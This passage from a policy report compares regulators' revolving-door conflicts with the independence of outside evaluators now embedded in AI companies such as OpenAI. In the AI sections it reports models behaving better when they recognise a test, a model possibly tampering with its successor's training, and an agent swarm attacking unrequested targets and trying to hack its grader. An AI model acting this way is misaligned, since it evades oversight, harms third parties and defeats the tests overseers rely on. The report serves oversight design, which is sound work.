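Both motives can affect the same person. An examiner might be thorough with banks in general but gentle with the one they hope to join. A study that compares people who left for industry with people who stayed could miss this favouritism, because the examiner would look thorough overall. Comparing how the same official treated different firms is better, but few agencies keep records that allow it.

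### Patent examiners and the law firms that hire them

The US Patent and Trademark Office does keep such records. Its examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent and how much the patent covers. Most inventors apply through a law firm, and law firms like to hire former examiners. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a newly qualified patent attorney can earn as much as $160,000. Supervisors must approve junior examiners' decisions but usually do so automatically. Correspondence between an examiner and a law firm carries both names on the cover sheet, so each knows who the other is.

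In the working paper *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018; revised 2024) linked more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and those examiners' later employers. The office assigns applications roughly at random within each specialised unit, so examiners could not simply pick easy ones from a favourite firm. Tabakovic and Wollmann compared each examiner's decisions on a future employer's applications with the same examiner's decisions on other firms' applications. They also accounted for some firms being more successful with every examiner.

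Patent examiners approved applications at a rate 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher when the applicant was a firm that later hired them. An examiner who would approve 65 of 100 applications from other firms would therefore approve about 74 to 77 of 100 from a future employer. Later patents cited the patents granted to future employers 21 to 27% less often, which suggests that the examiners had let through less important inventions.

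An examiner might simply have admired a firm's work, approved more of it and then applied for a job there. Three further results make this less likely to be the whole explanation:

- Examiners who later left for law firms were also more generous to other firms near their future employer. With the strictest controls, firms in the same postal area got 5 percentage points more grants, although they never hired the examiner.
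- The favouritism was stronger in years when private employers were hiring. It averaged 16 percentage points in years of strong job growth and 7.4 in weak ones.
- Examiners who later left were more generous to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed at the office showed no such pattern.

The evidence for the main result is thinner than the sample of a million applications suggests. When Tabakovic and Wollmann excluded applications from firms that later hired the examiner, their sample shrank by only about 170. Their lowest estimate is 8.5 points, with a margin of error from roughly 3 to 14. The results on nearby firms and universities matter more because they draw on many more applications. Together, the results are good evidence that the prospect of a job changes examiners' decisions.

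Examiners who later left for law firms were generally at least as good as their colleagues. Other patents they granted received about 6 to 9% more citations than their colleagues' patents. If the office had banned such moves, it might therefore have lost some of its better staff, and Tabakovic and Wollmann caution against reading their results as an argument for a ban.

### SEC lawyers who were tougher before leaving

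deHaan and colleagues studied 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 31% had left for private law firms, which often defend companies against the SEC. The researchers measured toughness by the money the SEC won, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive personally.

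In cases that involved damages, lawyers who later joined law firms won larger sums than their colleagues, but they did no better or worse on the other measures. The clearest difference was among those who joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC. Lawyers who joined a firm at the 75th percentile for such work won 28% more in damages than those who joined a firm with a typical amount of it. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to lead to criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to include charges against the chief executive.

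Lawyers who left for other kinds of law firm were not tougher. They should have been if the best lawyers simply won more and got more job offers, without the hope of a job changing their effort. The explanation may matter little to the public, since the SEC got strong results from the tougher lawyers either way.

Some results also suggested leniency. SEC lawyers who later joined specialist firms got weaker results on some measures if they had worked in Washington, close to the agency's senior officials, or if the firm they joined already employed many former SEC staff. Such a firm may be hiring for connections as well as skill.

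A more serious gap is that the study covers only cases in which the SEC filed charges. An official who wanted to do a company a favour could much more easily let an investigation lapse than lose in court, and the SEC does not publish the investigations it drops. The researchers tried to address this by examining cases with heavy press coverage, which the SEC could not easily have dropped. If lawyers in these cases did favours by choosing milder charges instead, the results should have been weaker there. They were not, which is reassuring, though only indirectly.

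### Banks that hire former regulators

Nobody has published a comparable study of individual bank examiners' decisions and their later jobs. Lucca and colleagues instead collected 34,064 online CVs of people who had worked for US bank regulators and compared the timing of their job moves with the number of severe enforcement actions, such as orders to stop an unsafe practice, in each state and year.

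More regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was intense. If banks mainly rewarded leniency, fewer would be expected to leave at those times. But strict enforcement also increases banks' need for people who understand regulators, so banks might hire more regulators then and still prefer the lenient ones. The researchers call the test "naïve to some extent" and say it cannot rule out favours in individual cases.

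Firms' behaviour after hiring a former regulator gives some idea of what they wanted. In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, Shive and Forster (2017) studied executives at US financial firms between 2001 and 2015. A firm's share price rose by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry on the day it announced it was hiring a former regulator. In the next quarter, its firm-specific share-price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its usual level, and it borrowed less. Firms that hired from an agency that did not regulate them showed no such change.

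This suggests that firms hire former regulators more for their expertise in managing risk than for protection. However, the hire may not have caused the drop in risk, because a bank whose supervisor has told it to take fewer risks might hire a former regulator as part of that effort. Shive and Forster also found little sign of lower fines or less enforcement in the two years before and after a hire, but they could see only public actions. Most bank supervision is confidential, and their data would not show whether an examiner had left a finding out of a report.

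### Why the job matters

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the jobs differ in who benefits from leniency. A patent examiner who approves a weak application helps a particular law firm please its client. An SEC lawyer who goes easy on a company helps that company, but the law firm that might hire the lawyer gets paid for the defence either way. A reputation for tough enforcement at the SEC may even bring such firms more work.

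It also matters whether future employers can see how skilled an official is. SEC lawyers argue against law firms that may later hire them, and those firms can see who prepares well. A strict patent examiner mostly creates delay and extra work for the applicant's law firm, so strictness is a poor way to impress that firm.

Bank examiners are closer to patent examiners than to SEC lawyers in two ways. A lenient report helps a single bank, which may later hire the examiner, and other employers cannot read the report to judge the examiner's skill. But bank examiners work in teams, and other officials review their main conclusions, so one examiner has less power to grant a favour. The SEC results are therefore little reassurance for a bank regulator, though the patent results probably overstate its problem.

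In *Navigating the Revolving Door*, Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang (2025) found that senior federal regulators who had moved between government and industry enforced rules more strictly than those who had not. A senior official's record is usually public, which fits the same explanation. Another possible explanation is that the strictest agencies attract people whom industry wants to hire.

### What the Federal Reserve knew about its leavers

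In its 2017 review, GAO asked the four Reserve Banks that supervised the largest financial firms about where their examiners had come from and where they had gone between 2011 and July 2016.

| Reserve Bank | Examiners | Hired from the financial industry | Left | Left for the financial industry | Destination unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 53 | 19 | 15 | 5 | 2 |
| New York | 514 | 131 | 143 | 69 | 54 |
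| Richmond | 52 | 7 | 25 | 4 | 5 |
| San Francisco | 63 | 27 | 15 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 682 | 184 | 198 | 80 | 71 |

At least 40% of those who left went to the financial industry, which included law firms, accountants and consultants serving it. The share would be 76% if everyone whose destination is unknown also went there. Of the 80 people known to have gone to the industry, 37 went to the largest firms, which these Reserve Banks supervised. GAO found only 14 people who had both come from the industry and returned to it, but it could count only those who did both within five and a half years.

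The large number of unknowns was one of GAO's main findings. Boston, San Francisco and the Federal Reserve's Board did not systematically record where people went when they left. The New York Fed asked, but some people did not answer or had no plans yet. The SEC had long kept such records.

Not knowing where examiners went undermined one of the Federal Reserve's own safeguards. When an examiner joins a firm they examined in the previous 12 months, the Reserve Bank must reread their work on that firm to check whether the prospect of a job influenced it. In 2020 GAO found the same gap at the FDIC, which was supposed to review the work of lead examiners who joined a bank they had examined in the previous 18 months but had no process for asking departing examiners about their new jobs. Asking takes little effort, and the answers would let researchers study bank examiners as Tabakovic and Wollmann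 studied patent examiners.

### The one-year rule for senior examiners

The main cooling-off rule for bank examiners comes from the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board Should Finalize Guidance to Clearly Define Those Considered Senior Examiners* (2020) describes the rule. Anyone who served as a bank's senior examiner for at least two of their last 12 months in the job may not accept pay from that bank, or from a company that controls it, for a year after leaving. Violators can be fined up to $250,000, banned from the industry for up to five years, or both.

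At first the Federal Reserve applied the rule mainly to the lead examiner at each large bank. The New York Fed added deputies in 2012. In November 2016 the Board extended the rule across the system to deputies, enterprise risk officers and anyone else with a leadership role on a team dedicated to one bank. Ordinary team members can still join the bank they examine, but the Reserve Bank must then review their recent work.

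The rule also leaves out people who lead horizontal examinations, because they do not work on a single bank. GAO questioned this, since the Federal Reserve was relying more on such examinations. Someone who compares controls at eight banks could later work for any of them, and each would welcome a mild report. The relationship with each bank is weaker than a resident lead's, but the patent results suggest that favouritism doesn't require a long relationship.

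Rotation can shorten the wait. Suppose a lead examiner moves from one bank to another at the start of January and resigns at the start of December. They spent only one of their last 12 months on the first bank, so they can join it at once. This is partly reasonable, because they have had no power over that bank for 11 months. But a bank that wanted to reward them for earlier leniency would wait no longer than if the waiting period had applied.

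A one-year wait is also a small deterrent. If a job at the bank pays $80,000 a year more and the examiner expects to stay for ten years, the wait costs $80,000 of an $800,000 gain. It costs less if another bank will employ them in the meantime. The three-year ban that Beim recommended would cost up to three times as much and would remove that alternative, because it would bar work anywhere in the industry.

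Many other cooling-off rules restrict only contact with the old agency. When Robert Khuzami, a former head of enforcement at the SEC, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, he could not represent the firm's clients before the SEC for a year. POGO, a group that campaigns on government ethics, pointed out in *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* that he could still advise his new colleagues behind the scenes.

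### Whether cooling-off rules work

The bank rule's effect is unclear. The Federal Reserve's inspector general checked four Reserve Banks, and none reported a senior examiner taking a restricted job in 2017 or 2018. Senior examiners there understood the rule, so it may have deterred them, but such moves may have been rare anyway. The Reserve Banks also disagreed about who counted as a team leader, and three years after the extension the Board had not finished guidance to settle this.

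Better evidence comes from a wider federal rule that depends on salary. Officials whose basic pay reaches a set threshold may not contact their former agency on business for a year after leaving. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) examined records on 22 million federal employees and found that unusually many in 35 agencies had salaries just below the threshold. The researchers estimated that 31% of the regulators in these agencies held their pay down, by turning down promotions or accepting smaller raises, and gave up about $11,000 each. The SEC was exempt until 2013, and its staff began to cluster below the threshold only after the exemption ended.

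This is strong evidence that officials value their freedom to leave and that even a one-year restriction matters to them. It also shows that a salary test is flawed, because the people most interested in an industry job can stay exempt. A rule based on a person's role, like the one for bank examiners, is harder to avoid if the agency defines the roles clearly.

The evidence that these officials were lenient is weaker. Agencies with clustering imposed 51% fewer paperwork requirements than others, but they also had different powers and oversaw different industries. Kalmenovitz and colleagues controlled for many such differences but still warn that whatever leads staff to cluster could also lead an agency to write fewer rules.

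They then built a model to estimate the effect of abolishing the restriction. Recruitment would rise by only 0.1% and leniency by 1.3%. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*, which summarizes another version of the paper, gives 0.07% and almost 3%. The estimated effect on leniency depends on the details of the model, but in both versions a short restriction deters hardly any recruits.

Stronger restrictions on later employment might deter more people from becoming examiners. Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2025), in *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection*, studied US states that limited what legislators could do after leaving office. Fewer new candidates, especially moderates and independents, stood for election in those states, and sitting legislators were less likely to leave. The comparison is loose because politicians and bank examiners have very different careers. But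 an agency worried about losing knowledge would benefit if its staff stayed longer.

Bank regulators have reason to worry about keeping staff. In the CVs that Lucca and colleagues collected, 88% of those who started in regulation in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. Some of this fall may not be real, since people are more likely to leave a short early job off their CV decades later. But the best-educated staff also left soonest, and a long ban would be most likely to deter them. A one-year ban on joining the same bank seems a sensible compromise, and extending it to the leaders of horizontal examinations would do little harm.

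### Hiring from industry into government

Regulators also recruit from the firms they oversee. Among the large-bank examiners whose previous employer GAO could identify, about half had come from the financial industry. They already know how a trading desk works or where a bank might hide a loss, so the agency does not have to spend years teaching them. The Federal Reserve bars them from working on their former employer for one year, and a Reserve Bank can extend that period.

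A one-year restriction may be too short. Kubic, Silva and Toynbee studied SEC staff who had worked for accounting firms and now reviewed companies' financial statements. *Conflicted Regulators* (2024), a summary of their study published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that oversight suffered when the company was a client of the reviewer's old firm. The effect could last several years, although the SEC restricted such assignments only in the first. The effect faded with time and was weaker for people who had held another job between the accounting firm and the SEC.

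In these cases, the reviewers were judging a client's accounts that their old firm had approved, so criticising the accounts meant indirectly criticising former colleagues. The reviewers had nothing obvious to gain, and the pattern fits cultural capture better than the hope of a job.

Not every study finds such an effect. deHaan and colleagues had data on the earlier careers of some of the SEC lawyers they studied, and those who had come from private law firms were no tougher or softer than the rest. Law firms represent many clients, which may leave their former staff with less loyalty to any one of them. The sample of 195 lawyer-case combinations was also small.

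Toynbee told Blumberg, in *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, that people from industry "have practical knowledge" and can focus on high-risk areas, "but they can also be biased", and that the SEC has few staff to spare if restrictions were longer. Agencies can keep most of the benefit by assigning recruits to firms other than their former employers. Someone from one large accounting firm can review its rivals' clients for the first several years and still use nearly everything they know. This is much harder in an industry with only a few firms, as with the AI companies whose former staff now work for outside evaluators and government AI bodies.

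## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Outside evaluators have mostly tested AI models for dangerous behaviour shortly before release. In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies supported embedding some of these evaluators inside companies, with access to their systems and staff. OpenAI announced its first four groups of embedded evaluators in November. The company's terms are much narrower than its chief executive had promised, so the evaluators may learn too little. They may also be too close to the industry, because some used to work in it and all need a company's permission to return.

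### Why testing a finished model is not enough

A developer saves copies of a model, called checkpoints, as it trains the model. Outside evaluators often received only the last checkpoint. Apollo Research, one of the four groups now working with OpenAI, studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why the last checkpoint is not enough.

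Companies often use a new model themselves long before they release it. A model with goals its developers did not intend could do harm then, for example by tampering with the training of its successor, and a test just before release would come too late. Much of the risk also depends on company procedures that nobody can learn about by questioning the model, such as whether monitoring software covers every place where a model runs and how staff respond to alarms.

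The remaining problem is evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary work, as staff at a nuclear plant might if they knew when the inspector was coming. Apollo Research and OpenAI have studied this together, and Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how they behave. An evaluator who can read records of training and internal use can see what a model did when it had less reason to suspect a test.

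An incident in 2026 strengthened these arguments. A swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. The agents also tried to hack the grader scoring their performance, as Ball (2026) recounts in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Apollo Research argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do embedded work, but its point about timing is sound.

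Apollo Research proposes that outsiders routinely assess the later stages of training as well as the finished model. They would examine intermediate checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at its training tasks, and the rewards it received. They would also examine how the company responded to warning signs, which may be the most useful part. The early evidence of corrosion at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant was in the company's own files, and an outsider who tested only the plant's output would have missed it.

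### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. He also announced that Anthropic was giving outside evaluators permanent access to its safety practices, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. The essay, which Ball quotes, justifies this access by saying that although Anthropic's reports on its own models already run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Longer reports would not solve this problem if readers still could not tell what was missing.

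Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise the same day, saying independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that the leaders of other large AI companies had joined the call by Monday. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also posted messages that evaluators took as support for embedding them in AI companies.

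These were essays and social media posts, not contracts, and "employee-like" can describe very different levels of access. A new engineer on a company's phone app probably cannot open the records of its most secret training run. A company could give outsiders the same access as that engineer and say it had kept its word.

Ten days later OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is clearly right for some findings, since publishing an unfixed security hole shows attackers where to look. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, another of OpenAI's four assessors, gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities that have a specific, feasible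 fix. It puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category.

That is a sensible distinction. If a model tends to flatter its users, no attacker gains from reading about it, and a delay mostly spares the company embarrassment. A long delay also does more harm in AI than in banking, because the company may have replaced the model by the time the report comes out.

### What the evaluators asked for

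On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on how embedding should work. More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Some signatories work for groups that hope to embed evaluators, including Transluce and METR, a nonprofit that assesses dangerous capabilities in AI models. The letter is therefore partly a statement by experts and partly a list of terms from prospective contractors, though these contractors know from experience what they have lacked.

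The first of its five conditions is independence. Evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. No frontier AI company (a developer of the most capable general-purpose models) should own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it. Evaluators should also refuse any payment or "other reward" that depends on their findings. An invitation to return could count as such a reward, although a company that withheld one would be unlikely to admit that the findings were the reason.

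The second condition is that companies should embed evaluators from several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. This would make it harder for a company to win over everyone who checks it. The evaluators could also cover gaps in one another's knowledge, since someone who studies how models behave may miss a weakness in the software that monitors them.

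The third condition is transparency. Evaluators should be free to publish their methods, their findings and the terms they worked under, and to speak to the company's board without going through its managers. The company could ask for redactions for a limited time, but only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. The fourth condition would protect evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits, and give them funding they can expect to keep after an unflattering report.

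The last condition defines Altman's phrase more exactly. Evaluators should have the same access as "highly privileged employees", specifically the senior staff who do comparable risk assessments inside the company, and should be able to talk to relevant staff candidly and one to one. The access given to the engineer on the phone app would not meet this standard.

None of the five conditions limits how long an evaluator may stay, whereas the NRC moves its resident inspectors after at most ten years in one tour. The signatories probably did not set a limit because they were still trying to get into the companies. But the omission would eventually matter if evaluators had permanent access of the kind Anthropic announced.

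The letter refers to AEF-1, a more detailed standard that the forum had published earlier. Bak-Coleman (2026), a critic, describes its independence rules in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. The company under evaluation must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist covers whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or one of its direct competitors. METR and Transluce have already used AEF-1 in published evaluations.

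The letter is stricter than AEF-1 on one point, because it would bar any frontier AI company from owning or governing an evaluator. As Bak-Coleman reads AEF-1, its rule on control covers only the company under evaluation, so Anthropic could control a group that assesses OpenAI if the group disclosed Anthropic's stake. The letter's rule is better because a competitor may want a harsh report as much as the evaluated company wants a mild one.

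### OpenAI's first four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Broadly, they will study whether models behave as their developers intend during training and internal use, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch any that did not.

Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator on AI, quotes the main terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. In the first stage, the team can examine selected models and checkpoints, including unreleased ones, along with relevant training data, test results and records from OpenAI's monitoring systems. It can also talk to researchers who can explain this material. Apollo will publish two reports describing its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it could not assess.

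OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it supports one of Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. The rule is a reasonable compromise as written, but its effect depends heavily on how the two sides apply it, because an unfavourable finding about a secret training method will nearly always involve confidential information.

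The terms are stricter for anything Apollo learns in conversation, which it may publish only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If Apollo has access to the system's logs, it can look for the gap and report it. If not, it has to ask OpenAI to attest to what the engineer said. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers that it did and explain how this limits the conclusions.

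Some rule like this is reasonable because people misremember and an evaluator can misunderstand a casual remark. But the company decides whether to confirm evidence against itself, and readers may find it hard to tell whether a refusal hides a serious problem or protects a trade secret. Apollo's right to report refusals is valuable mainly because a long list of them would make the company look bad.

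OpenAI also limits employees' access to the evaluators. It has approved certain staff to talk to Apollo, and if anyone else gets in touch, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, NPR reports. Boeing put similar limits on its delegates before the 737 MAX crashes, and the FAA did not hear from the one who was worried about faulty sensor readings. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to staff who have not been approved, but an employee with a complaint about a manager may not want the company to know about the conversation.

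Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks on site at OpenAI from early December, reviewing the company's own tests for problems such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the terms. Its staff will see some of OpenAI's internal tests, many transcripts from earlier runs and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI refused. OpenAI pays for the computing power and provides devices and workspace, but Transluce takes no fee.

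Two of these terms differ greatly from the letter. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property "and other non-public information", which covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator is there to see. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though the strongest reason for embedding evaluators was that dangers can arise in such models before the public uses them.

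The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can raise disputes with it directly. This is a safeguard because the committee can act on a danger that the public never hears about. But it works only if the committee has the expertise to understand the report and is willing to press managers about it.

OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are legitimate concerns. Still, giving a company a say in who checks it is risky, as the old pollution audits in Gujarat showed. OpenAI has less power than the factories did, because it did not pick the team. If OpenAI ever rejected someone known for harsh reports, Transluce could help readers judge the decision by publishing how many people OpenAI had rejected and the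 general grounds.

Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to search for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI chose the run, but METR can set its own priorities within it and look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. METR is also due to test how well OpenAI's monitoring works. It therefore depends less on OpenAI to point out the risks than the FAA did on Boeing.

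Unlike the other outside evaluators, Goodfire, a company that studies what goes on inside models (interpretability), is producing findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of them. To Mowshowitz, this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but helping a company's engineers is a different job from checking them on the public's behalf. A financial auditor who also advised the client on its bookkeeping would have the same problem.

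The pilots are short. Six people working for four months amounts to two years of work for one person, not much more than one OCC examiner needed just to learn about JPMorgan. The comparison is a little unfair, because Apollo has a narrow set of questions and has worked with OpenAI before, including on training methods meant to stop models from scheming against their developers. That experience should save time, but it also means that Apollo may be assessing the results of methods it has helped to study, and may find it harder to conclude that they failed than an evaluator with no prior involvement would.

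Permanent access to Anthropic should allow evaluators to learn more, if they get to see enough. In early November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. NPR reported that the findings alarmed some people in the field and led to calls for regulation. Later that month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and described voluntary steps Anthropic had taken toward them. The test for the other leaders who supported embedding in September will be whether evaluators can publish comparable terms and reports.

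### A narrower promise

OpenAI says the November agreements fulfil commitments it made under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but points out that the announcement did not mention Altman's much stronger promise of 12 September. He welcomes the pilots, since nobody forced OpenAI to run them, and calls the partners credible. But the partners do not have an employee's access, and Transluce says its own access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

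Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. These omissions are serious because messages between colleagues often show who objected to a decision and what worried them, while official documents record the decision itself. The New York Fed's files, for example, did not fully explain why it had dropped its planned reviews of JPMorgan.

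OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said evaluators were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The point about standards is weak, because the AI Evaluator Forum had published its five conditions two months earlier. OpenAI may think those conditions go too far, but it could say which ones and why.

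The need to protect secrets is a better defence. A rival or a hostile government would pay a great deal for the details of a leading model, and each extra person with access makes a leak more likely. Evaluators accept this reasoning themselves. Apollo Research's security norms limit sensitive information to as few people as is practical. But the risk of leaks is a much stronger reason to restrict access to a model's source code than to restrict conversations. An employee can describe a warning that managers ignored without revealing how the model works.

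The strongest criticism came from people who had worked on safety at OpenAI. The company fired three of them in the autumn, and all three later said they feared it was backing away from embedded evaluation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. Korbak knew firsthand what outside investigators had been able to see, although people who have lost their jobs may judge a former employer harshly. The firing also meant that OpenAI lost someone who knew what such investigators need just before it brought in more of them.

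Evaluators need more than access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on decisions about developing models. Under the terms Transluce published, it can go to the board committee but cannot delay a model. Its influence will depend on how OpenAI's managers and directors respond to what it tells them.

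### Whether the evaluators are independent

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that evaluators and AI companies are closely connected through funding and staff, which better access would not change. Wealthy investors put money into AI companies and also into charities, many of which are connected with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. The charities fund evaluation groups, and people move between the companies, the charities and the groups. The chief executive of one group, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and then ran an AI programme at a charity. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if a foundation tied to oil companies paid for the inspectors of oil companies.

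Charitable funding is still better than a fee from the company. A company that pays its evaluators has a direct hold over them, as Gujarat's factories had over their auditors, but it has no such hold over a group funded by donations. Donors could bias the work in either direction. A donor with shares in the company would gain from a reassuring report, but many of these donors give because they are afraid of AI and might be more disappointed by an evaluator who found nothing wrong. Their influence could also affect which dangers evaluators study, for example by drawing attention toward human extinction and away from everyday harms to users. Bak-Coleman dismisses claims that AI is poised to destroy humanity as the work of cranks, and this view may explain some of the hostility to charities that take such claims seriously.

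The criticism of AEF-1 is more specific and easier to act on. Its checklist covers whether evaluators work for the company now, but not whether they worked there last year, recently finished a consulting job for it or are waiting for an offer. Medical and scientific journals usually ask about a period of years, and Bak-Coleman cites one that uses 48 months.

Bak-Coleman also gives examples of relevant ties that the AEF-1 checklist missed because of these gaps. One researcher left OpenAI, joined METR and was credited in a report evaluating OpenAI, but the report's checklist did not mention the earlier job. Another had advised OpenAI on the risks of persuasion by AI and later co-wrote a Transluce report that covered one of OpenAI's models. These examples don't show that either person went easy on OpenAI. People sometimes leave a company because they disagree with it, and they might judge it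 more harshly than a stranger would.

The SEC's accounting reviewers did worse when checking clients of their old firms, which is still a reason to ask evaluators about past employment. A rule covering only current jobs would not have flagged any of those reviewers.

The most awkward example is METR's November report on Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No". That was accurate because the question did not cover job talks, which is the weakness Bak-Coleman describes. METR reported the talks in the disclosures section, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them. The report also alarmed many of its readers, so it does not look like a favour to Anthropic.

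It is unclear whether the hope of a job at an AI company would make evaluators more lenient, as it seems to have made patent examiners, or tougher, as it seems to have made some SEC lawyers. An evaluator's reports are public, so a thorough one can impress future employers, as a well-argued SEC case can. But the company that benefits from a mild report is also the one offering the job, as with the patent examiners. The simplest precaution is to exclude evaluators from work on any company with which they are discussing a job. Apollo Research already excludes staff who have a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation.

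METR's conflict policy contains a broader test, which Bak-Coleman quotes. Staff write down any conflicts in full, along with what the people concerned contributed, and ask whether a reasonable outsider reading this would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The test is good because it covers ties that no checklist could list in advance, but METR's staff have to apply it to their own colleagues. People who know someone to be honest are poor judges of how that person's job history looks to strangers, so METR would do better to let someone outside the organisation decide the difficult cases.

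The usual defence of these ties, which is largely true, is that very few people can assess a frontier model and most of them learned how at the companies or at groups close to them. The journal's 48-month rule only requires authors to disclose such interests. Evaluators would lose very little expertise under a fuller disclosure rule, so the shortage of experts is a poor reason not to have one. It is a better argument against long bans. If evaluators had to exclude everyone who had worked for an AI company in the past four years, some would lose the staff who know best where a training run can go wrong. But instead of excluding them, a group can often assign a former OpenAI employee to Anthropic and a former Anthropic employee to OpenAI.

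That arrangement brings back the problem of competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, before Goodfire agreed to work inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not forbid the work on that basis. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. According to a news report cited by Mowshowitz, OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire refused. The refusal is decent evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but its owners may still expect another offer one day, which would be worth far more to them than any salary.

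### The wish to be invited back

Companies may influence evaluators mainly by controlling their future access. Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator who worries that anything short of a glowing report will mean no job offer and no further invitations, and argues that AEF-1 cannot solve this problem. An evaluation group needs access to do its work, attract staff and persuade donors that it matters. If it thinks it has an 80% chance of a second invitation after a mild report and a 50% chance after a harsh one, it has a reason to soften its report even if nobody at the company threatens it.

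Transluce is in roughly this position. It and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, and Transluce will be writing about OpenAI this winter while the details are still unsettled. It has given no sign that this will soften the report, and its decision to publish its terms in such detail suggests it is not timid. An audit firm whose contract is up for renewal faces similar pressure, except that Transluce could lose access rather than a fee.

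Sending different people each time would not help much. As with a change of audit partner, the organisation's interest would stay the same, and a new team from Transluce or Apollo would want to be invited back as much as the old one did. Having several groups inside the same company is more useful, because a group that leaves out a serious problem risks having another group report it. Transluce's plan to publish each request for access that OpenAI refuses is also more useful, because people could at least see if a company shut out a group soon after a critical report.

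The evaluators could also agree not to replace any group that a company has excluded for its findings. The agreement would be hard to keep, since each evaluator would be giving up access that it wants and could tell itself that some oversight is better than none. NRC inspectors don't face this choice, because the operator has to let them in whatever they wrote in their last report.

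## Government AI institutes and proposed AI regulators

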